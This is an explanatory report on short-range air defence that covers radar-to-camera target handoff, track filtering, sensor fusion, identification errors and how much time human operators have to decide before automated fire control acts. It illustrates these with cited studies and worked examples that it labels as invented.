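# Radar Cueing, Sensor Fusion and Automated Fire Control in Short-Range Air Defence: What Human Operators Decide

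## What is short-range air defence, and what happens between detection and firing?

Short-range air defence protects troops, ships and sites against aircraft, missiles and drones that approach at low altitude and close range. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for the US Congress, *U.S. Army Short-Range Air Defense Force Structure and Selected Programs* (2020), gives the US Army's definition, which covers any capability that destroys, neutralises or deters low-altitude threats so that forces can move and important sites stay safe. This includes the weapons that ordinary units carry as well as those of specialist air defence units.

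Cold War planners expected short-range air defence to face attack aircraft and helicopters. Drones and cruise missiles, which fly to their targets on wings like small pilotless aircraft, became a concern as they spread. Rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs followed once defenders could detect and destroy them in flight. A crew needs to know whether a drone of a few kilograms belongs to the enemy, a friendly platoon nearby or a hobbyist, but it does not need to know who owns a mortar bomb falling on its camp. In the chapter *Defensive Counter-Air Operations*, Schmidt and Pronk (2021), two officers at the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, regard the growth of private flying as a particular problem for identification in peacetime.

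The weapons are rapid-firing guns, small missiles and, increasingly, interceptor drones that fly into the target. Some systems can also disable a target electronically. One vehicle may carry several weapons. The US Army's SGT Stout has eight Stinger missiles, a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and its own radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Maneuver Short-Range Air Defense (M-SHORAD) System* (2026).

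Longer-range systems do area defence, keeping attackers away from a whole region or a group of ships. Short-range systems mostly do point defence, protecting one particular thing. Schmidt and Pronk say this can be a single person when the threat is a small drone, because the drone is already near by the time a sensor can track it steadily. Sources disagree about where to divide the two categories. The Congressional Research Service treats Israel's Iron Dome as short-range, while *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study built on a catalogue of twenty-eight air defence systems, classes it as area defence. The steps between detection and firing are much the same in both categories, so evidence about longer-range systems is often relevant to short-range ones.

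### One object, from detection to assessment

Suppose an unknown object is approaching an airfield at dusk, flying low and not very fast. The airfield has a search radar, a gun, and a camera with an infrared channel, and a computer connects them.

The radar picks up a new echo. One echo means little, since birds, weather and traffic on a hillside also return radar energy. Software usually filters out many of these unwanted echoes, known as clutter, before anything appears on an operator's screen.

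As more echoes arrive, the computer links them into a **track**, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. The display shows the track as a numbered symbol with a line for its heading. If other sensors contribute, the computer may combine their measurements into one track or one identification, which is called **sensor fusion**. The combined result is easier to read than several separate pictures, but it can hide how many sensors contributed and whether they agreed.

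A search radar covers a large area of sky, while the camera sees only a narrow part of it in detail. The system therefore sends the camera a **cue**, a position from one sensor that is used to point another. In US Army usage, a cue can also include a tentative identification. Radars can also cue each other, and Schmidt and Pronk describe surveillance radars that cue tracking radars to reduce their workload and reaction time. A **target handoff** passes the track itself, with any identity label attached to it, to the next sensor, crew or weapon. The label matters as much as the position, because someone who receives "track 14, hostile" begins with a different assumption about the target than someone who receives "track 14, unknown".

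The camera turns to the position given by the radar track, a warm shape appears, and an image tracker keeps it in the centre of the picture. For the first time, the operator can see an image as well as a symbol. The image is a second source of information, but it is only partly independent of the radar, because the radar track directed the camera and the operator has already seen the symbol. Whether the shape is the object the radar detected depends on the geometry of the handoff from radar to camera.

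**Identification** is the judgement that a tracked object is friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. It rests partly on the object's image. Bode and Watts explain that the system also works out the object's course and speed and compares them with approved engagement zones, which are based on data about the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. People drew up those zones and supplied that data earlier, perhaps days before the object took off, and a mistake in either will affect every track that crosses the zones. Many systems also have **IFF** ("identification friend or foe"), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence does not prove that it is hostile, because the equipment may have failed, and airliners and hobbyists' drones cannot answer a military query. The crew also consults its rules of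 engagement, the standing orders on when it may use force.

These steps do not always follow the order shown in diagrams. Schmidt and Pronk use a six-step American sequence, "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", in which "fix" means identify and comes before sustained tracking. They include a second identification check in the "target" step, just before approval. The crew can use this check to correct the first judgement if it has since received new information, such as an image or a radio reply. If it has only the original label on a newer screen, the check adds no new evidence.

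When there are several objects in the sky, a person or a computer must rank them. *TEWA decision support*, a review of research on threat evaluation and weapon assignment, treats a target's capability to do damage as fairly straightforward to assess, but its intent as often very subjective. Velocity is one of the factors it suggests for judging intent. This is sensible but indirect evidence, since a pilot in trouble may also fly fast toward an airfield. Bode and Watts's table of the whole sequence lists human operators at detection and assessment and again at engagement. It lists only the command module at prioritisation. This is the computer that processes the radar data, and it works from parameters that people have programmed in advance. An operator with a few seconds will naturally look first at the top of the list.

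**Fire control** is the computation that aims a weapon at a moving target and determines when a shot is possible. A shell takes time to arrive, so the gun must point at where the target will be when the shell gets there. An operator can see that the gun is following something but cannot check the calculation.

Next, someone in the crew or at a headquarters confirms the target's identification, checks that the shot complies with the law and the rules of engagement, and approves or refuses it. Schmidt and Pronk insist that commanders settle beforehand who holds this authority, because a crew that has to find out during an attack will not have time to use it.

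After the gun fires, the crew assesses the result. Schmidt and Pronk list the possible outcomes as an all-clear, another engagement or a warning to the sites under threat. All three concern whether the threat has gone, so shooting down the wrong aircraft would count as a success under this check.

### Who sits at which console

Crews are organised in different ways, but the same jobs recur. One operator watches the air picture, follows the tracks, and enters or corrects their identity. Another, often the gunner, works the camera and the weapon. A commander or controller gives permission to fire and talks to other units. In a vehicle, a few people sitting close together do all of this, and one person may do two of the jobs. On a warship, a team shares the work. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* calls them "watchstanders". They search for, detect and classify every aircraft and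 surface vessel in their area, and they can confuse one track with another.

The jobs may also be done many kilometres apart. Most air defence systems belong to a larger network, as Bode and Watts point out, and can receive targeting data from radars that the crew does not operate. A gunner may then be acting on an identity that a person or computer at another site assigned to the track several minutes earlier. To question that identity, the gunner needs to know where it came from and have someone to ask.

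### In the loop, on the loop, and the four functions

A person is **in the loop** if they must act before each engagement, and **on the loop** if the system engages by itself unless they stop it. These arrangements correspond to steps five and six on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory paper, applies to air defence. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, it allows the operator a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the operator does nothing, the system therefore fires at step six but not at step five.

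Bode and Watts draw the line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. In their scale of human control, a person who approves a target picked by the machine is "on the loop", while people who deliberate about specific targets or choose from a list are "in the loop". They argue that when the system runs at machine speed, the duty to approve becomes much like a short-lived veto. In their table of the firing sequence, however, they use the more common sense, in which an operator who must approve the release of a weapon is in the loop. The distinction by default action is easier to apply, since it can be established from how a system works. Their objection still matters, because a required button press shows that a person acted but not whether that person had any means of judging the target.

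That judgement may suffer from **automation bias**, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequately checking it against other evidence. An operator may be showing this bias if they see a hostile label, glance at a blurred shape and take the shape as confirmation. But an operator who agrees with the machine is not necessarily biased, since the machine may be right and the operator may have checked.

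A single scale from manual to automatic is too coarse to describe such a case, because a system can be highly automated at one point in the chain and hardly at all at another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a system does into four functions and lets designers choose a degree of automation for each. The following table applies these functions to the airfield example.

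| Function | Steps in the chain | With little automation | With much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Detection, cue, camera search | An operator scans the radar screen and points the camera by hand | The system finds the object and turns the camera toward it |
| Analysing information | Track, identification, threat ranking | An operator plots the course and weighs speed, radio reply and image | Software forms the track, labels it and scores the threat |
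| Choosing an action | Choice of target and weapon, permission | A commander compares the options and picks one | Software selects a target and a weapon, with or without a veto |
| Carrying out the action | Aiming, shot | A gunner aims and fires | The computer aims and fires |

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" concern only the two lower rows. Even if a gun cannot fire until a soldier presses a button, the steps in the upper rows may be fully automatic. The soldier then relies on information they did not gather and may be unable to examine. The reverse is also possible in principle. A crew could search for and identify a target by eye, designate it, and then leave the aiming and firing to a computer. Both arrangements mix human and machine work, but the person decides very different things in each.

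Designers can use the model to decide how much to automate, as well as to describe existing systems. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it, so they first ask how each degree of automation affects operators' mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. They then consider the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision. By these criteria, a designer could reasonably automate the search for objects heavily and still be cautious about automating the choice to fire.

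### How the work moved from gunners to machines

In the Second World War, gunners did nearly all the work between detection and firing. Crews on American warships kept an attacking aircraft in their sights by hand, and the Mark 14 gunsight, as Bode and Watts recount, corrected for the distance the aircraft would cover before the shells arrived. Radar extended the range of detection, and fire-control radars later supplied the measurements for aiming, but early radar changed little about command. Hawley and colleagues describe gun units that worked largely on their own, fired at whatever threatened them and relied on a "curtain of steel". Missiles, introduced from the mid-1950s, were too expensive to fire this way. Commanders now had to pick one unit to fire one or two missiles, and computers first shared the information for that choice and later recommended which unit to pick. At sea, navies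 needed faster defences against anti-ship missiles. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with such missiles in 1967, navies turned to close-in guns that could react faster than a crew. The American Phalanx, which can detect, track and fire within preset limits, entered service around the end of the 1970s.

The US Army disbanded much of its short-range air defence in the early 2000s because it believed the air force would keep hostile aircraft away, and it moved the soldiers to units it needed more. Drones made that assumption unsound. The Congressional Research Service reports that the first SGT Stout vehicles reached a unit in April 2021, and that by April 2026 the army had equipped three battalions and most of a fourth. The revived force also has a public field manual, the Department of the Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022).

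Over the same decades, the operator's job changed from working a weapon against one threat at a time to supervising a process that handles many. According to Hawley and colleagues, this change has repeatedly caused operators to lose track of the wider situation and their own skills to decay. A gunner using the Mark 14 sight found the aircraft, judged what it was and followed it by eye, and the sight supplied one correction. Today's operator may first see the object as a labelled symbol at the top of a list, with the gun already pointing at it.

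## How does a radar pass a target to a camera or infrared tracker?

A radar passes its target to a camera because neither sensor is sufficient alone. The radar sends out radio waves and measures distance well by timing the echo. It also measures how fast the object is approaching or receding from a shift in the echo's frequency. It works equally well in darkness and is little affected by weather, but it measures direction less well, and the echo usually contains too little detail to show what the object is. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, a public guide to drone detection, describes the usual sequence, in which radar or radio sensors detect an object and cameras may then confirm that it is a drone.

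A small error in direction becomes a large error in position as distance grows. *CubeDN* (2025) tested a small radar and found drone position errors of about 15 cm within 3 metres and about 1 metre at 12 to 15 metres, largely because of errors in angle. At 2 km, an error of half a degree shifts the measured position by about 17 metres.

A single camera measures direction precisely and shows shape, but it does not measure distance. An infrared camera forms its picture from heat, so it works at night, though Ding, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology*, note that its images have lower contrast and resolution. One infrared data set in their review contains drones as small as 12 by 5 pixels in a 640 by 512 picture. Birds are a particular difficulty because their heat profiles overlap with those of drones, according to *EGD-YOLO* (2025). *AI-driven Intrusion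 Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, reports that software also mistakes airborne debris for drones, especially at long range. If an operator sees a few warm pixels where the radar track predicted an object, there is good reason to think that something is there, but the pixels are much weaker evidence that it is a drone, and they do not show whose drone it is.

Some sites add radio receivers, which pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot, or microphones, which pick up the noise of its propellers. Both can help identify the drone, but receivers work only when the drone or its pilot is transmitting, and microphones work only at short distances and in fairly quiet places.

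### Prediction and correction

Radar measurements arrive one after another, and each is slightly wrong. The textbook method for turning them into a track is the Kalman filter, a procedure that alternates between prediction and correction. First the filter moves the object forward along its last known course, usually on the assumption that its speed and direction have not changed. When a new measurement arrives, the filter compares it with the prediction and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

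new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is the gain, a number between 0 and 1 in this simple case. Suppose the filter predicts that an aircraft is 1,000 metres east of the radar, with a typical error of 10 metres, and the radar then measures 1,030 metres, with a typical error of 20 metres. The filter uses the squares of these errors to weight the two values, so K is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 1,006 metres. The estimate moves only a fifth of the way towards the measurement because the measurement is less reliable than the prediction. The filter also lowers its stated error from 10 metres to about 9.

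A badly wrong measurement could still pull the track off course, so a tracker normally applies a gate, which tests whether the measurement is plausible given the prediction. Dickerson, Kearney and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection*, followed a drone over an outdoor research site with a filter of this kind. They accepted a measurement only if it fell inside the region where 95% of genuine measurements should lie. When one failed the test, the filter "coasted", continuing on prediction alone until the next acceptable measurement. Coasting maintains a track through a short gap, but the symbol on the screen keeps moving smoothly without any sensor data, and an operator cannot tell that this is happening unless the display marks it.

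The filter in this trial held only six numbers, three for the drone's position and three for its velocity, so it had no estimate of what the object was. In an air defence system, software or an operator attaches an identity to the track separately, and that identity can stay the same while the position changes several times a second. The track can therefore become more accurate while the identity remains as doubtful as it was at the start.

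### From track to camera

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls the automatic cueing of a camera by a radar "slew to cue". The sequence has five steps:

1. The system takes the latest track and the time to which it refers.
2. It converts the object's position into the direction in which the camera must look.
3. It predicts how far the object will have moved by the time the camera is looking.
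4. The camera turns, and software or an operator searches the picture.
5. If there is something in the picture, software or an operator decides whether it is the object in the track, and the image tracker begins to follow it.

More than one radar may be involved in passing a target to a camera. Unmanned Airspace's *KONGSBERG selects Echodyne radar for its PROTECTOR C-UAS weapon systems*, a trade report based on a company announcement, describes a weapon station that can receive a track from a distant search radar, refine it with its own small radar and use that radar to cue its optical sight. In that case, the target is handed off twice before the gunner sees it through the sight.

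How often the camera finds its target depends heavily on the conversion and the prediction, as an example with invented round numbers shows. Suppose the radar's bearing error has a standard deviation of 0.5°, so about two-thirds of its bearings are within half a degree of the truth. The camera sees 1° to either side of where it points, which is a strip 70 metres wide at 2 km. If nothing else is wrong, and ignoring errors in height, the target is in view whenever the bearing error is below 1°, or two standard deviations, which happens about 95% of the time.

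This figure assumes perfect **registration**, meaning that the radar and camera use the same north, the same clock and the same coordinates for their own positions. If the crew sets the camera's north 1° away from the radar's, the camera points, on average, one half-width away from the target, and the chance of seeing it falls to about 50%. Taking more radar measurements averages out the radar's random errors but doesn't reduce this offset, because the wrong north shifts every measurement by the same angle. The Kalman filter can't detect the offset from the radar's measurements alone, because they are all consistent with one another.

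Registration errors too small to notice on the equipment can still matter. Cheng and Cao (2025), in *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking*, examined a common method of calculating an object's position on the ground from its place in a camera image. A half-degree error in the assumed tilt of the camera shifted the calculated position by 2.7 metres in one case and 4.1 metres in the other. In air defence, a misaligned radar can have far worse consequences than an empty camera picture, because it also shows friendly and civilian aircraft in the wrong places. A misaligned radar was part of the sequence of events that led to the shooting down of flight PS752, described in a later section.

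Delay causes a different kind of error, because the target keeps moving while the radar processes its data, the network sends it and the motor turns the camera. If the target crosses the camera's line of sight at 50 m/s and the system ignores a delay of 0.5 seconds, the camera points 25 metres behind it. At 2 km, this is an angle of about 0.7°. The target is still in view on average, but close to one edge, and the chance of seeing it falls from 95% to about 71%. At 1 km, the angle is 1.4°, which puts the target outside the view on average, and the chance falls to about 19%.

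The remedy is to timestamp every measurement and predict the target's position forward. Even if the track's speed is wrong by 5 m/s, half a second of prediction leaves an error of only 2.5 metres, and the chance in the example returns to about 95%. This works only if the sensors share a clock. The *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023), a British government specification for networks of sensors, requires every device to synchronise with a central time server and every message to carry a timestamp. A sensor joining the network must also declare how large its errors are, which later allows software to weigh its reports.

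Crews can sometimes distinguish the two errors. A wrong north reference shifts every object by the same angle, including stationary ones such as a parked vehicle or a mast, while an uncorrected delay affects only moving ones. An operator who knows this can check whether the sensors are aligned by pointing the camera at a landmark, but must do so before the attack begins.

A wider camera view would also help to find the target. If the invented camera covered 2° to either side, it would have the target in view over 99% of the time, even with the uncorrected delay. But the same number of pixels would be spread over twice the width and height, so the target would fill only a quarter as many. The operator would therefore recognise it less often, and other objects would be more likely to appear in the same picture.

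### Which object in the picture belongs to the track?

**Data association** means deciding which measurement, or which object in a camera's view, belongs to which track. This is trivial when one aircraft is alone in a clear sky. But suppose the camera in the invented example shows a small drone 20 metres to the left of the predicted position and a gull 5 metres to the right. A rule that picks the nearest object will pick the gull. The radar's bearing error at this distance is typically about 17 metres, so both objects are consistent with the track, and position alone is not enough to tell which one the radar is tracking.

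Software can add other evidence. Cheng and Cao used a neural network to estimate whether a radar echo and an image came from the same object. Their program accepted a match if the network's confidence was above 0.8 and the two positions were within 3 metres of each other. It then tried to pair the remaining objects by position alone, with the same 3-metre limit. When tracking objects over time, it added a new detection to an existing track only if the two had the same category, so that a detected person could not be added to a car's track.

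This last rule prevents many mix-ups, but it depends on the category being right. If the program has classified a car as a truck, the rule keeps the next correct detection out of the track. The rule also can't separate two objects of the same category, such as a friendly and a hostile drone of the same model. Cheng and Cao acknowledge that it remains unclear what kind of features the network uses to match echoes and images, which is a further drawback for anyone who must answer for its matches.

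### Nothing, the wrong object, or the wrong label

How much an empty camera picture should lower the operator's confidence in a radar track depends on the quality of the handoff. Suppose the crew is 90% confident that the track is a real object and that the camera would show any object within its view. In the well-aligned version of the example, where the camera misses a real target only 5% of the time, an empty picture should reduce that confidence to about 30%. With the uncorrected delay, where the camera misses 29% of the time, confidence should fall only to about 72%. An operator who does not know about the delay will therefore dismiss a real object too readily. Searching again also takes time, which the next section covers.

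A camera that locks on to the wrong object gives no such warning. The picture is sharp and the image tracker holds steady, but the operator sees a bird or another aircraft under a different object's symbol. The FAA lists both among the false targets that can draw a camera away when they cross its field of view, and adds that a radar may wrongly register a larger manned aircraft in the distance as a new target. The error may become apparent later if the directions of the camera and the radar track drift apart. But some systems use the camera's measurements to update the track, so after a wrong lock the track follows the wrong object too, and the disagreement that could have exposed the mistake disappears.

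In the remaining case, the camera finds the right object but the operator receives the wrong identification. Every geometric check succeeds because the sensors are looking at the same object. In the warship system that Thomas et al. (2001) describe, computers pass the identification to each other along with the combined track. Everyone on the network can then use one identification for as long as the track lasts, which makes a shared picture useful but also means that they can all share an error. More accurate tracking cannot correct the identification, because it adds no evidence about what the object is.

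If the camera failed during Cheng and Cao's tests, their program continued to follow objects with radar and took each object's category from its existing track, because it had no other source. The label "person" or "car" was then based on an earlier judgement rather than a current observation. In a weapon system, an operator who looked at the screen ten seconds after such a failure would need to know how old the label was.

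### What a fused display leaves out

*Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (Tao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of sensor fusion. Software can combine the sensors' raw data, features extracted from that data, or preliminary identifications made separately from each sensor's data. Combining raw data preserves the most information but is most sensitive to noise. Combining identifications is simpler and needs less communication, but any uncertainty in each identification has to be conveyed in a short summary.

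SAPIENT, the network that Marshall and colleagues specify, works mainly with such summaries. Each sensor reports what it has detected. A central program fuses the reports into tracks and alerts, and generates most of the instructions to the sensors, such as a request for an image. A later British Standards document has replaced the 2023 specification. The current government page, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, states that the UK Ministry of Defence has adopted the standard for defence against drones and that NATO is adopting it as the basis of its own. According to the page, SAPIENT gives users a "single, coherent view of the environment". The page also states that artificial intelligence inside the sensors can produce false alarms, inconsistencies and errors, and presents fusion as the solution.

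Fusion works well if the sensors make different mistakes. A bird that resembles a drone on radar may look like a bird on camera. Fusion helps less if the sensors make the same mistake or, as is common, if only one of them has any relevant evidence. When Cheng and Cao's program matched a radar detection with a camera detection, it took the position from the radar and the category from the camera. This is sensible, since each sensor supplied what it measured best, but the resulting symbol could mislead an operator. An operator who saw a single labelled object that both sensors had detected might reasonably assume that both supported the label, when it came only from the camera.

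A display can avoid this by showing where each part of the symbol came from. In Marshall and colleagues' specification, each message includes the sending device and the time, and detection reports can link to images. A display could use these records to show that the position came from radar half a second ago and the category from a camera eight seconds ago. Experiments on people, which this report discusses later, would have to test whether an operator under pressure would read these details.

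Grant (2002), writing about networks of US air defence sensors, reports simulations in which radars that joined an operation without proper integration only made the shared picture less consistent and less clear. One aircraft may then appear as two tracks with different identities. The FAA advises buyers of drone detection systems to ask how the product handles duplicate targets from overlapping sensors, and whether its combined display has an authoritative source.

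### Counting the same evidence twice

When a second source agrees with the first, it should make an operator more confident only if it adds information the first did not provide. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how large the difference can be. It is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of the probability that a statement is true to the probability that it is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by a **likelihood ratio** gives the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false.

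Suppose 10% of unknown aircraft are hostile, so the odds that any one of them is hostile are 1 to 9. If an aircraft shows an indicator, perhaps an unusual approach path, that is nine times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for any other, the odds become 9 to 9, or a probability of 50%. A second, independent indicator of the same strength multiplies the odds by nine again, to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

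But suppose the second indicator repeats the first. The crew enters "hostile" because of the approach path, headquarters copies the label into its own picture, and a minute later the crew sees that headquarters also shows the aircraft as hostile. Once the crew had entered the label, this message would have arrived whether or not the aircraft was hostile, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. An operator who treats it as independent confirmation will put the probability at 90%. Many real cases lie in between. If the second indicator overlaps with the first and, given the first, is only three times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a non-hostile one, the correct probability is 75%.

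Software derives both "outside the civilian corridor" and "heading for the base" from the same radar track, so an error in the radar's north alignment could make both false, even though they look like two separate facts.

This problem also occurs in networks of robots and sensors that exchange estimates. In an example from *State Estimation* (2026), two devices repeatedly combine each other's position estimates as if they were independent. Their stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even though all their information comes from a single source. *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020) shows mathematically that labels behave similarly. Counting a measurement twice raises the probability of the leading category, so if the measurement was wrong, the system becomes more certain of the wrong answer.

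The solution is to count information the two sources share only once. In the example, this means dividing by nine once after multiplying by nine twice, which brings the odds back to 1 to 1. To do this exactly, a system must know what information each report already contains. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes this as tracking the "pedigree" of the information and notes that the exact method requires it for every earlier exchange. A crew can do something similar by asking who first identified the aircraft and on what grounds. If every answer leads back to the same operator or radar, the crew has only one piece of evidence.

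### What recent tests measured

Cheng and Cao's study was civilian, aimed at self-driving cars and traffic monitoring. They mounted a small radar and an ordinary camera on a tripod and recorded people and cars in a parking lot, then on a campus street and at a busy intersection in light rain. The table below compares each sensor alone with the combined system. The percentages are shares of the real objects present, counted frame by frame.

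| Test | Sensor | Real objects missed | False objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lot (first scenario) | Radar alone | 21.9% | 0.03% |
| | Camera alone | 3.7% | 0.00% |
| | Combined | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Urban intersection | Radar alone | 31.7% | 0.05% |
| | Camera alone | 6.2% | 0.03% |
| | Combined | 0.3% | 4.5% |

Fusion nearly eliminated missed objects, but it produced false ones at a rate of about 4%, while each sensor alone produced almost none. The researchers attribute this to imperfect matching. For example, if the radar and camera positions for one pedestrian are more than 3 metres apart, the program's rules prevent it from pairing them, and it may show two pedestrians.

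In frame 139 of one of their recordings, the radar detected something that did not exist, and the combined output showed it as a person. By the program's rules, a radar detection without a camera match has no category, so the label probably came from a wrong match or an existing track. The program had deleted the false person by frame 152 because it found nothing of the same category nearby. This mistake is tolerable in traffic, where braking for an imaginary pedestrian is usually better than overlooking a real one. For a weapon, the consequences of the two errors compare differently, and the false object might exist during exactly the few seconds in which an operator has to decide.

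A combined system in air defence can show a labelled object that is not there through the same mechanism, but the percentages from these tests do not apply. The parking-lot area measured 25 by 12 metres, the objects moved on the ground, and nobody had to act on the output. The researchers took their reference positions from their own earlier fusion method, with manual corrections, so these were not fully independent. They ran the program five times on each recording and got stable results, but this does not show how it would perform on another day.

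The trial by Dickerson and colleagues is closer to air defence because the target was a drone, though this too was a civil test at a university research site. A commercial radar measured the drone's position in three dimensions every quarter of a second. A network of radio receivers on towers located it in two dimensions about every four seconds, using the signal from a transmitter the drone carried. A Kalman filter combined the two sets of measurements.

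Before any checks, the radio positions were wrong by 472 metres on average, and the worst by more than 4.8 km. The gate removed 81 of the 206 positions, and the rest had an average error of 26 metres. Similar checks on the radar reduced its average error from 26 to 21 metres but left 23% of the flight without radar coverage. The combined track covered the whole flight with an average error of 22 metres, so it was no more accurate than the checked radar data. The researchers conclude that the benefit of fusion was that it suppressed very large errors and filled the gaps. The filter coasted for about 5% of its steps, and its average error during those steps was 28 metres.

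These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The drone flew mostly straight lines at nearly constant speed, as the filter assumed. The researchers also set the filter's error figures by comparing the sensors' readings with the drone's known position, which a crew facing an unknown aircraft would not have. The test used one drone and no camera, and the filter did not try to identify anything, so the results don't show whether a system that tracks this well would also identify its targets correctly.

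Tests of identification have too few realistic examples without drones. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a preprint on combining several kinds of sensor, reports that its radio detector missed only 13 of 1,776 samples that contained a drone and raised false alarms in 14 of 384 samples without one, or 3.6%. An alarm was therefore about 27 times as likely when a drone was present as when none was, which makes it strong evidence. But if only one sample in a hundred contained a drone, as might be true on a quiet day, Bayes' rule gives a probability of just 22% that an alarm was genuine. The camera's test pictures all contain drones, so they cannot show how often it raises false alarms. The recordings of drones and of background noise came from different collections, so the software may have learned to recognise the collection rather than the drone.

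*PATH* (2026) describes a cautious handoff in which one drone passed the task of following a target to another, with no weapon or human decision involved. The receiving drone first located the other by a printed marker, which gave the two a common frame of reference. It took over only after the two drones' views of the target had agreed for 350 successive frames, or seven seconds. In three attempts the agreement did not last long enough, and the handoff timed out instead of going ahead with what might have been the wrong object.

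## How long does the chain leave for a human decision?

An air defence crew faces an approaching target, so it cannot simply abandon a doubtful handoff as the drones in the *PATH* tests could. The crew's deadline for deciding depends mainly on the target's speed and the weapon's range. The fire-control computer calculates this deadline, along with many other values that the crew cannot easily check.

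### What fire control computes

The computer works out where the target will be when the shot arrives, whether the weapon can reach it there, and which of several targets to engage first.

If a shell takes two seconds to arrive, a drone crossing at 50 m/s travels 100 metres before it does, so the gun aims at empty sky 100 metres ahead of the drone. An operator can see in the camera picture whether the image tracker is locked onto an object and whether that object moves as the track predicts, but cannot check the aim point by eye.

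The computer works out whether a shot is possible by comparing the target's predicted position with the weapon's range and with any directions in which the crew has forbidden it to fire. The crew can check part of this, because the picture may show a hangar or a second aircraft in the line of fire. Distance is much harder to judge, because a small drone nearby and a large one far away can look the same against the sky. The crew therefore has to rely on the computer's estimate of how long a shot will remain possible.

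The operator can partly check the order of targets too, though the nearest target isn't always the most urgent. A drone 2 km away at 50 m/s arrives in 40 seconds, while a missile 9 km away at 300 m/s arrives in 30. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes a system in which software gives each aircraft a threat value for each place the unit is defending, then uses these values to propose engagements to the operator. An earlier review, *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), treats any aircraft as a threat if another part of the system has classified it as hostile, near hostile or unknown, so an unidentified airliner can appear on the list of threats.

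The review describes two ways of matching weapons to targets. The software can start with the most dangerous target, give it the best weapon and move down the list, or it can look for the plan that works best against all the targets together. An operator can follow the first method, at least for the top few targets, but cannot check the second by eye, because even six targets and three weapons allow 729 ways to assign each target one weapon.

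### The decision-time formula

**Decision time** is the time left for a person between a usable track and the last useful shot, after the machine's own steps:

decision time = (range at usable track − range at last useful shot) / speed − machine time

A track is usable once it is steady enough to act on. The last useful shot is the latest one that can stop the target before it does harm. Its range is the target's distance when the weapon fires. Machine time includes turning the camera, processing the image and calculating the shot. The following table applies the formula to two invented targets flying straight towards the site at constant speed.

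| | Drone | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 m/s | 300 m/s |
| Range at usable track | 4 km | 7 km |
| Range at last useful shot | 1 km | 1 km |
| Time between the two | 60 s | 20 s |
| Machine time | 15 s | 15 s |
| Decision time | 45 s | 5 s |

The radar has a usable track of the missile at almost twice the distance it does for the drone, yet the operator has one-ninth as long to decide. The time the machine takes also matters more for the missile. If engineers cut it from 15 seconds to 5, the operator's time rises from 45 seconds to 55 for the drone but triples from 5 seconds to 15 for the missile.

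Both results are upper limits, because the operator may be looking at something else when the alert appears and may need to call a headquarters before giving permission.

### Six drones at once

If six of these drones arrive together and one operator must judge them all, the operator still has 45 seconds in total, or 7.5 seconds per drone. If a proper check of the camera image takes 10 seconds, the operator can check four drones, with 5 seconds left. If one handoff from radar to camera fails and uses up 10 seconds, the remaining 35 are enough to check only three.

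The example is optimistic because it assumes that the machine processes all six drones in the same 15 seconds, that the camera moves between them instantly, and that the weapon can deal with all six before the deadline.

An operator in the loop must either approve firing at the last two targets without checking them or let them through. If the operator is on the loop, the system fires at both regardless of what they are.

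The order in which the machine presents the drones now determines which ones a person checks. Suppose one of the six is a friendly drone on its way home. If the list were in random order, the operator would reach that drone two times out of three with four checks, and half the time with three. But the list is not random, and a ranking that looks sensible can make the operator less likely to reach a friendly drone. Suppose the software ranks the objects from most to least likely to be hostile, with correct probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97%, 95%, 70% and 60%. An operator who checks the first four will, on average, check 0.11 non-hostile objects and leave 0.7 unchecked. Starting from the bottom of the same list, the operator would check 0.78 on average and leave 0.03 unchecked.

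A list ranked by danger is therefore a poor guide to where a human check is most useful. If the operator reverses the list, a definite attacker may get closer while they study a doubtful object. One compromise is to approve the two surest targets based on their labels and use the four checks on the rest. That is reasonable only if the software's probabilities are about right, which the operator cannot test during the attack. Real rankings also account for arrival time, so a doubtful object may be near the top because it will arrive first.

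Duplicate tracks leave the operator less time for each decision. If one of the six drones appears as two tracks, the operator has about 6.4 seconds for each of seven tracks. In Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, an interview sponsored by the manufacturer L3Harris, Shand calls the human operator the most constrained resource in drone defence. He argues that a system which raises ten alerts for one object creates work, and that software should merge the alerts before the operator sees them. The interview is sales material, but the calculation above supports his claim that duplicates add work.

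In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) recommend displays that automatically group low-priority tracks when many arrive together. Grouping reduces the demands on the operator's attention, but it also makes a wrong ranking more serious, because the operator may never open the group that contains an object the software has underrated.

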